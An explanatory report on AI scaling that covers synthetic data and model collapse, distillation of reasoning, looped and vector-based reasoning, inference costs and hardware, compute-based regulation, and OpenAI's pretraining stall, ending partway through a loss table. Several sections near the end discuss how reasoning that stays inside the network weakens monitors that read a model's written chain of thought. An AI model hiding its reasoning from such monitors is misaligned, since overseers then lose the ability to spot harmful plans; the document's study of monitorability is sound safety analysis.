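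Synthetic text is already a large part of some training sets. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for that family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens in all.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also badly degrade a model. In a 2024 study, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how such models gradually lose information about the original data, a process researchers call model collapse.

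When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model writes a million documents to train the next model. Even if it reproduces the fact at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents contains it. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact. Each model's errors also pass into the next one's training data.

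This experiment replaced all the real text in every generation, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if the original text stays in the training set and synthetic text accumulates beside it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work that found that adding new real data in each round also prevents collapse.

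Some researchers doubt that mixing real and synthetic data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted in such mixtures, and another that argues accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some researchers use the word only for errors that grow without limit, while others use it for any lasting disadvantage compared with training on real data alone, even if errors stay bounded.

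Pretraining results are fairly reassuring about training on a single generation of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration with rephrased text, though mixtures containing textbook-style synthetic text showed some of the predicted signs. They did not test repeated generations, so deterioration could still be a risk if the web gradually fills with model output.

### Passing reasoning on to the next model

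Reasoning models have made a newer kind of synthetic data possible. A model generates long chains of thought about a problem, a verifier checks the answers, and developers train the next model on the successful chains. The new model can then solve in one attempt problems that took its predecessor many. With the same amount of reasoning, it may also solve harder problems, and developers can train the following model on those solutions. DeepSeek used one round of this process to build R1. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples with acceptable answers from an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning, then trained its base model on them.

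By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about whatever produced it, but such a loop may help a model learn more of the information the data already contains. When Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text from a teacher of the same size, the student did clearly better than the teacher. One explanation is that the student combines the patterns its teacher found with others that it finds from its own random starting point, much as an ensemble does.

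Long reasoning works in a similar way. A proof adds nothing that the axioms don't already imply, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. A model that learns from the finished proof doesn't have to repeat the search. Distillation stores the result of past computation in a model's parameters, where later models can build on it.

The verifier adds information from outside the model. If one attempt in a thousand is right, learning which one provides about ten bits. For 600,000 problems of that difficulty, this comes to less than a megabyte, which is tiny compared with trillions of tokens of text. But all of it is about which lines of reasoning work, which web text rarely explains. When a model is distilled from a stronger one, it also gets what the stronger model learned from its own data. That helps explain why distillation from stronger models widened the range of problems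 a model could solve in experiments by Yue's group, while reinforcement learning alone did not.

AlphaZero, the game-playing method that Jones used for Hex, shows how much such a loop can improve a model. Search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns from them, and the next search starts from a stronger network. The rules of the game allow unlimited practice and determine exactly who won. Proof checkers and test suites provide almost as reliable a check in mathematics and programming, but developers still need problems that the current model can solve only occasionally. In most other subjects, a flawed argument can pass the check and end up in the next model's training data.

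## Can a model think more without writing more?

A reasoning model gets extra computation by writing more tokens, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before each token. A looped model sends each token through some of its layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters or training text, so looping suits developers who have computing power to spare but limited memory or text. The idea, also called recurrent depth, goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

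### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into vectors, the next four form a block that runs repeatedly, and the last two produce the prediction:

e = P(x), then s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for each loop i, then output = C(s_r)

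Here x is the text, P the first layers, e their output, R the repeated block, C the last layers and s_i the state after i loops. The starting state s_0 is random. The block receives e again on every loop, which keeps the process stable and tied to the question. With 32 loops, the eight layers do as much computation as 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers used once each.

Training used 795 billion tokens. The researchers varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work at different depths. They calculated adjustments from only the last eight loops. Calculating adjustments for a loop takes twice as much compute as running it forward, so the shortcut roughly halves the block's training compute at 32 loops.

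The finished model solved none of the GSM8K mathematics problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. The number of loops that helped varied by task. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, scores came close to their peak after eight loops. On a set of school science questions, scores levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 or more.

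### Equal parameters or equal compute

The researchers also trained a single-pass model, which had the same number of parameters but ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems and the single-pass model solved 1.8%. But the looped model needed about as much training compute per token as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, roughly nine times as much as the single-pass model. With the same total compute, the single-pass model could have trained on about nine times as much text.

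Geiping and colleagues tested their looped model alongside the OLMo models, ordinary models from the Allen Institute for AI, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute. The FLOP figures below use the 6ND rule, with N set to 32 billion for the looped model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 34.8% | 31.4% |
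| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.1% | 28.4% |
| OLMo-7B, July 2024 | 7 billion | 2.75 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 50.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 61.9% | 60.6% |

OLMo-2 did far better with about the same compute, though it was trained on five times as much text. The three OLMo models differ so much that the choice of training data probably matters more here than looping does. The looped model also had less capacity to store facts. On the science test OpenBookQA, it scored 8 points below OLMo-2, but only 4 points below when the prompt supplied a relevant fact.

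ByteDance's Ouro models had far more training, on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their whole stack of layers four times. They matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much compute as one pass through 10 billion, so the saving is mostly in the memory needed to store parameters. The paper's controlled tests indicated that looping improved how the models used their knowledge but did not let them store more of it.

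When researchers hold compute fixed, ordinary dense models have generally outperformed looped ones. *SMELT* (2026) cites a scaling law, fitted by Schwethelm and colleagues, in which r passes through a block are worth r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes use as much compute as four separate blocks but are worth only 1.9. Looping seems to improve reasoning more than it improves loss. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth whether the depth came from loops or from new layers, and on basic reasoning tasks loops had 1.19 times the effect of new layers.

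### Deciding when to stop

An easy token may need fewer loops than a hard one. Geiping and colleagues had their model stop looping once its predictions barely changed from one loop to the next. They measured the change by the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where q and p are each token's probabilities before and after the latest loop, and set the threshold at 0.0005. If only two tokens are plausible and a loop moves the likelier one from 79% to 80%, the divergence is 0.0003 and the model stops. A move from 75% to 80% gives 0.007, so the model continues. This rule needed no extra training and lowered the score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56.

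Ouro learns when to stop. After each pass, a small gate assigns a probability to stopping there, and the output comes from the first pass at which the sum of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. If the probabilities are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% and the threshold is 50%, the output comes from the third pass, where the sum reaches 80%. In an article on looped transformers, the machine-learning writer Raschka points out that Ouro's released software calculates all four passes before choosing one, so stopping early saves no computation.

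### The 2026 results

The best evidence that looping can be worth the compute it uses comes from *SMELT*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance. They used MoE models, which can regain parameters with little extra compute by adding experts. One of their ordinary models has 12 layers, and its looped counterpart runs the middle six twice, making 18 layer passes. To offset the extra compute, the looped model shortens each token's vector from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. It then restores the lost parameters by increasing the experts per layer from 192 to 288. Changes to attention keep the memory needed for earlier tokens about the same.

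The looped models had a lower loss at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters, after training on identical text. The fitted curves imply that they need 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to reach the same loss, and their advantage grew with the compute budget. Running the layers twice worked better than running them three or four times. At 10^21 FLOP the saving was 14.7%, equivalent to a leverage of about 1.2, compared with seven for Ling-mini-beta from sparsity. The largest run used roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/300 of Chinchilla's training compute, so it is unknown whether the advantage keeps growing at frontier scale.

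Developers can also add loops to an existing model. In *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with loops that doubled its compute beat an 8-billion-parameter version without them. Loops also improved a 30-billion-parameter MoE model on every benchmark. In experiments on a smaller model, however, gains flattened beyond five loops. Adding loops to a fixed model therefore fails the first of the three tests, although the SMELT results suggest that looping may keep helping when the rest of the model grows too.

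The largest looped model may be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported in September that part of Astra uses looping, and OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn also cites studies in which looping saved 50% to 90% of computing power, far more than SMELT found with compute, parameters and memory all matched.

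### Parallel streams

A model can also spend more computation on each token by running several versions of the input through the same parameters at once. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), each version produces its own prediction, and the model combines them. This resembles an ensemble, but with only one set of parameters to store.

The benefit depends on how correlated the streams' errors are. If the errors of P streams are independent, a simple average divides the part of the loss that comes from limited model size by P. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, it multiplies that part by (1 + (P − 1)ρ)/P. Eight streams with independent errors would cut it to an eighth, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would cut it only to 56%, and no number of streams could cut it below half. The researchers fitted a practical version of the law to models trained on 42 billion tokens,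 so the evidence comes from small training runs.

Streams run side by side, so they add less delay than loops. But they don't make the network deeper and can't replace loops or written steps on problems where each step depends on the last.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also keep a chain of thought but leave out the words. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without first choosing a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes this from looping because each internal thought still takes up a position in the sequence the model attends to, as a written token would.

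A vector can carry much more information than a token. Geiping and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits. Each vector in their model has 5,280 numbers, which take up about 84,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Many of those bits may hold nothing useful, but a vector could represent several possible answers at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

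The Full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design that Raschka describes, passes on both the written token and the previous token's final vector. A one-billion-parameter base model with this design wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its solutions were no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

### Why models still write their reasoning

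No frontier developer is known to have replaced written reasoning with any of these methods. One reason is that written chains can be much longer. Running every layer twice doubles the depth of each pass, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 passes, each of which can build on the last. Looped models can also write out their reasoning, as one version of Ouro does.

Loops increase the computation needed for training, and chains of vectors also make training harder to run in parallel. With ordinary text, every token is available from the start, so the model can process all positions at once. A model that reasons in vectors has to calculate each one before it can start on the next, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Looping mostly avoids this problem, but it still needs memory to store separate attention results for each pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers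 twice, performed worse when its developers tried sharing these results between passes.

Looped models can also be unstable. Geiping's group had to abandon two large runs. In the first, the model's internal vectors became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. A different normalisation and a much lower learning rate fixed this. Trained models can also fail when they loop more times than they did in training. According to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), Ouro-1.4B then keeps restarting its reasoning with "Wait" and "Hmm" until it runs out of tokens. Editing its parameters let it run one more loop than it was trained for without losing accuracy.

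Finally, there is no collection of useful internal vectors for a model to imitate, as there is of written proofs and worked solutions. Looped models can learn from ordinary text, as Geiping's did, because the loops only have to improve the next prediction. But ordinary text doesn't show what the intermediate steps in a long chain of vectors should be. A verifier can still check the final answer, but nobody can read the chain to find where it went wrong, and developers can't easily reuse it to train a model with a different internal structure.

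### Ordinary models need less writing too

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their working, even when they weren't designed to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which models had to answer mathematics problems this way. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra's reported loops might account for some of the improvement.

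Better pretraining seems to be an important cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes also improve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence that this kind of reasoning is strongly correlated with lower perplexity. The correlation doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of larger or deeper networks, since all of these tend to lower perplexity. Either way, developers who improve pretraining can expect more unwritten reasoning, even without adopting loops.

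### What overseers lose

Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it and, after an incident, can help investigators tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. If the reasoning stays inside the network, overseers have to infer the model's plans and intentions from its actions or try to interpret its internal vectors.

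Written reasoning was never a complete record of a model's thinking, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make monitoring less useful. Still, in almost every setting that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examined, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. The same study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

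## Who pays for the extra computation, and what limits it?

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer, no matter how many people use the model. Either the developer absorbs that cost or users pay more. As Ord points out, OpenAI began charging ten times as much for access to the models that think longest.

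### A break-even example

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, took 10^25 FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The developer could improve the answers by having the model write ten times as many tokens. By Ord's rule of thumb, five times as much training compute would give about the same gain. If the larger run increases parameters and training text by the same factor, the new model has 2.2 times as many active parameters, so each 1,000-token answer also takes 2.2 times as much computation.

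The larger run costs an extra 4 × 10^25 FLOP. In return, each answer takes 1.55 × 10^15 FLOP less than a long answer from the original model, so the larger run becomes cheaper after about 26 billion questions. In general, the break-even number of questions is

(m − 1)C / (2NT(k − √m))

where C is the original training compute, N the active parameters, T the length of a short answer in tokens, k how many times longer the long answers are, and m the increase in training compute that gives the same gain. Estimates of m for tenfold thinking range from 3 to 10, which puts the break-even point between 12 billion and 66 billion questions. A service that answers a billion questions a day would pass 26 billion in less than a month.

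For rare, hard problems, however, longer thinking can take less compute than extra training. A developer can save long thinking for the questions that need it, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every question. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing that many tokens with the model in this example would take 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute needed for the extra training.

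Developers of widely used models have been overtraining them, which shifts compute from use to training. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the compute-optimal size for their training budgets.

### Ord's case

According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models but needed roughly 30 times as many tokens to reach their headline results. Leading developers were already spending more on running models than on training them, so a thirtyfold increase in running costs mattered a lot. Selling more answers doesn't spread out the extra cost, because every answer incurs it.

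Ord also argued that the alternatives to longer thinking were nearly exhausted, because scaling up pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that using reinforcement learning to match the jump between two GPT generations would take a million new data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity. In a later version of the argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will require deployment costs to rise by orders of magnitude.

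In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, and an agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly rate, and compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

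At the task length where each model was cheapest per hour, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Hourly costs rose steeply near the limits of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects a growing gap between what agents can do and what is worth paying for.

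The evidence is rather weak. It covers few models, and METR estimated the OpenAI prices from those of the older o1, which was unusually expensive. The method probably also overstates costs. METR's chart shows the budget it allowed for each task. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks need the largest budgets. Dividing such a budget by the shorter horizon gives a higher hourly rate than that of a typical successful attempt.

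### The falling price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that long reasoning can be expensive at first but argues that it does not stay expensive. Once a large model can solve a problem, developers can distil its reasoning into a smaller one. They can also teach models to reason more concisely, while chips and serving software keep improving. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

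Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the cost of a given task generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But the decline could slow if models below a certain size can't be good general agents, and benchmarks may exaggerate it, since small models trained on a larger model's output do disproportionately well on them.

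Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different prices. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. This measure leaves out how many tokens a model writes. A model that costs half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much to use.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They looked at the cheapest models at each level of performance between April 2024 and October 2025. After excluding closed models, whose prices include a profit margin, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms. Ruiloba Portilla applied a similar method to the benchmarks in the Artificial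 Analysis Intelligence Index. The median fall was 73-fold, but a weighted average gave 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether it included one group of results distorted by o1's high price.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead tracked prices within each tier of the market. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These falls are much smaller because the models in each tier also improved.

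| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a group of benchmarks at a fixed score | 73-fold (median) |
| Du | Price per token, cheap models | 1.9-fold |
| Du | Price per token, mid-priced models | 1.6-fold |

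Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any earlier transformative technology.

### Does this answer Ord?

These falls apply to abilities that some model already has, while Ord's claim is about abilities that no model has yet. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked what it cost to run each new model on a benchmark, regardless of its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, the average cost stayed roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. On GPQA Diamond the cost rose. Larger models and longer reasoning had used up the savings, so people who always used the newest models got better answers without paying less.

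This still leaves room for a lot of progress without higher spending. If the cost of every ability falls tenfold a year, a fixed budget will buy next year what ten times the budget buys now. On OpenAI's chart for o1, ten times more thinking added about 30 points on the AIME exam. Costs per task rise only if developers increase thinking faster than prices fall, and through 2025 the two rates were fairly close. The data so far don't show the orders-of-magnitude rise that Ord expects.

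But the argument covers only abilities that a larger budget can already buy. Once a model has levelled off, more thinking won't get it to the next level, and falling prices don't indicate when a better model will get there. Epoch AI's reply therefore shows that the burden on any particular ability is temporary, but not that the frontier itself gets cheaper.

Total spending has grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. The bill covers training and research as well as serving customers, and customers now ask for far more work, so its growth is weak evidence about the cost of a single task.

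### Waiting for memory

Prices depend on how well chips are suited to writing tokens, and their speed at this is often limited by reading memory rather than by arithmetic. To write a token, the hardware has to read all the active parameters from memory. Kimi K3 has 104 billion of them, or 104 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second and performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly like Nvidia's B200, would take 13 milliseconds to read the parameters and about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Splitting the work over several chips shortens both times but leaves the ratio at about 250 to one.

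Serving many people together helps, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. For parameters that every token uses, about 250 simultaneous users would keep the arithmetic units busy. Kimi K3's router sends each token to only 1/56 of its routed experts, so the model would have to process about 14,000 tokens at once for the average expert to receive 250. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheapest to run on a busy service. Training doesn't have this problem, because the model processes many tokens of known text at once. So a FLOP used to write an answer usually costs more than a FLOP used for training, which lowers the break-even point in the earlier example.

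The whole model also has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of ten 288-gigabyte chips before it processed any text. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested systems that spread large MoE models over many chips. According to a summary on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, Nvidia racks with 72 closely linked chips produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the older Hopper generation. Linking so many chips helped less when each user wanted very fast answers, because the system then served users in groups small enough for eight chips to handle.

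Generating tokens faster for each user costs more, because the hardware serves fewer people at once and more of it sits idle. One way to reduce this cost is to have the model guess several tokens ahead and check them in a single pass, so that reading the parameters once can produce more than one token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that, at 150 tokens a second per user, this cut the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

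### The growing context

A model stores vectors for every earlier token so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token. Llama 3-70B has 80 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.33 megabytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes. At a million tokens, the context of one user would take up more than twice as much memory as the model.

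A chain of thought ten times as long needs ten times as much memory by the end and holds it for ten times as long. If context memory is the main constraint, the cost of an answer therefore grows with the square of its length. Newer models lower this cost considerably by storing much smaller vectors or attending to only some earlier tokens.

Agents need especially large amounts of memory because they keep long records of their work and return to them after every action. SemiAnalysis describes how serving systems move stored contexts to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives and send each conversation back to the chips that hold its earlier text. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind attached to AI chips, now makes up 63% of the chips' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier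 agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Ord notes that if each task took a hundred times more thinking, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks.

### More chips or different ones?

More chips let a developer serve more people, run more attempts in parallel and hold more parameters and contexts in memory. They help much less when one person is waiting for one long chain of reasoning. At 150 tokens a second, a million tokens take almost two hours to generate. The 10 million tokens that McFadyen's group allowed on some benchmarks would take more than 18 hours if the model wrote them in a single chain.

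Splitting each layer across more chips can speed up reading from memory, but the chips then have to exchange results before the next layer can start. If Kimi K3 needed two exchanges per layer and each took five microseconds, the exchanges across its 93 layers would take 0.93 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit it to about 1,100 tokens a second, however many chips it used. Guessing tokens ahead, faster connections and fewer layers can each raise that limit.

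| Limit | Do more chips help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users or parallel attempts | Yes | Cheaper chips |
| Room for experts and contexts | Yes, with fast connections | More memory per chip, smaller caches |
| Reading parameters for each token | Partly | Faster memory, larger groups of users |
| Delay between dependent steps | Hardly | Faster connections, fewer layers, guessing ahead |

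Demand for long reasoning therefore changes which chips are worth buying. The think tank IFP estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a 1.5-fold advantage over the older H200 in training, while in serving the advantage ranges from almost nothing for many workloads to fivefold for those that suit Blackwell best. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better-suited hardware accounts for the difference and has eased the memory limits.

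### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models or companies need extra oversight. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test. A US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26 FLOP but had no revenue test. These rules are based on the assumption that the most dangerous models took the most compute to train.

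Longer thinking weakens that assumption. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more thinking to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla considers this unlikely in practice because the gains from thinking level off before that point, and models with more training did better with every amount of thinking. Both accept that regulators should allow for some boost from thinking when they set a threshold.

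More efficient training may be a bigger problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish also said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore catch Grok 4 but miss most of the newer Claude models.

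backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that the disclosed figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, but a reply there by Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. California uses its threshold to identify companies, so a single model above it could bring a developer under the law. Many of the Claude models may also exceed the EU's lower threshold, although Anthropic says that some used considerably less than 10^26.

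International agreements that rely on finding large training runs face a harder problem. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters far smaller than the largest data centres. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already.

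Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained in long reasoning, though this would make the rules more complicated. Regulators could also test what models can do with a large thinking budget. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, and under its code of practice developers should take test-time compute into account. SB 53 doesn't allow California to do the same. Even a well-chosen threshold may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since the AI Act's requirements apply once a model goes on the European market.

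Other proposals track how a company uses all its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this public, along with two other measures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every GPU-hour and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Their limit would cover long reasoning that a company uses for its own research, which a limit on individual training runs misses. A company could still disguise research as customer use, and Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to prevent this. They argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

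## Had pretraining stopped improving?

Ord assumed that scaling up pretraining had stalled when he argued that better AI will cost more to run. Many people in the industry thought so in late 2024, and OpenAI's figures now suggest that the base models behind its products barely improved between 2023 and the end of 2025. They improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's base models seem to have kept improving throughout, so the stall was probably specific to OpenAI rather than a limit of scaling up pretraining.

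### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some staff thought Orion was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said data was not growing because "we have but one internet".

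The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the project. New problems came up each time, and a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 30 times GPT-4o's price for input and 15 times its price for output. It was much better at recalling facts, answering 62.5% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, beat it by 79.7% to 71.4% on GPQA's science questions and by 61% to 38% on SWE-bench Verified's software tasks. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. In August it released GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

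### Four explanations

If the returns from pretraining were exhausted, as Sutskever's remarks suggested, a larger run would bring little improvement at OpenAI or anywhere else.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's runs went wrong. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. That December, The Information reported that the company had been fixing bugs in its pretraining.

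A lack of hardware may also have slowed pretraining's progress. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the largest available in late 2024, could do about 3.5 × 10^26 useful FLOP in 100 days, only 17 times GPT-4's total. Another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 required bigger sites. A forum comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicted that the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be finished in 2026. With around 400,000 newer chips, such a campus could do ten times as much computation as the 2024 cluster.

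Finally, reinforcement learning may have offered OpenAI larger gains for the same compute, because it still used so little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI gave this as the main reason for GPT-5's smaller training run. With limited chips and time, OpenAI got more from further training a smaller model than from pretraining a larger one. A smaller model also needs less compute for each practice attempt during reinforcement learning.

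The pretraining loss measures the base model alone, so it can separate these explanations better than benchmark scores, which reflect every stage of training at once.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers rarely publish the loss of their best models, because competitors could use it to compare their progress. Pachocki (2026) did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, arguing that developers should use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. Pachocki regards pretraining as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. In Pachocki's view, most other AI techniques use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

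The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into perplexity and bits.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
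| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
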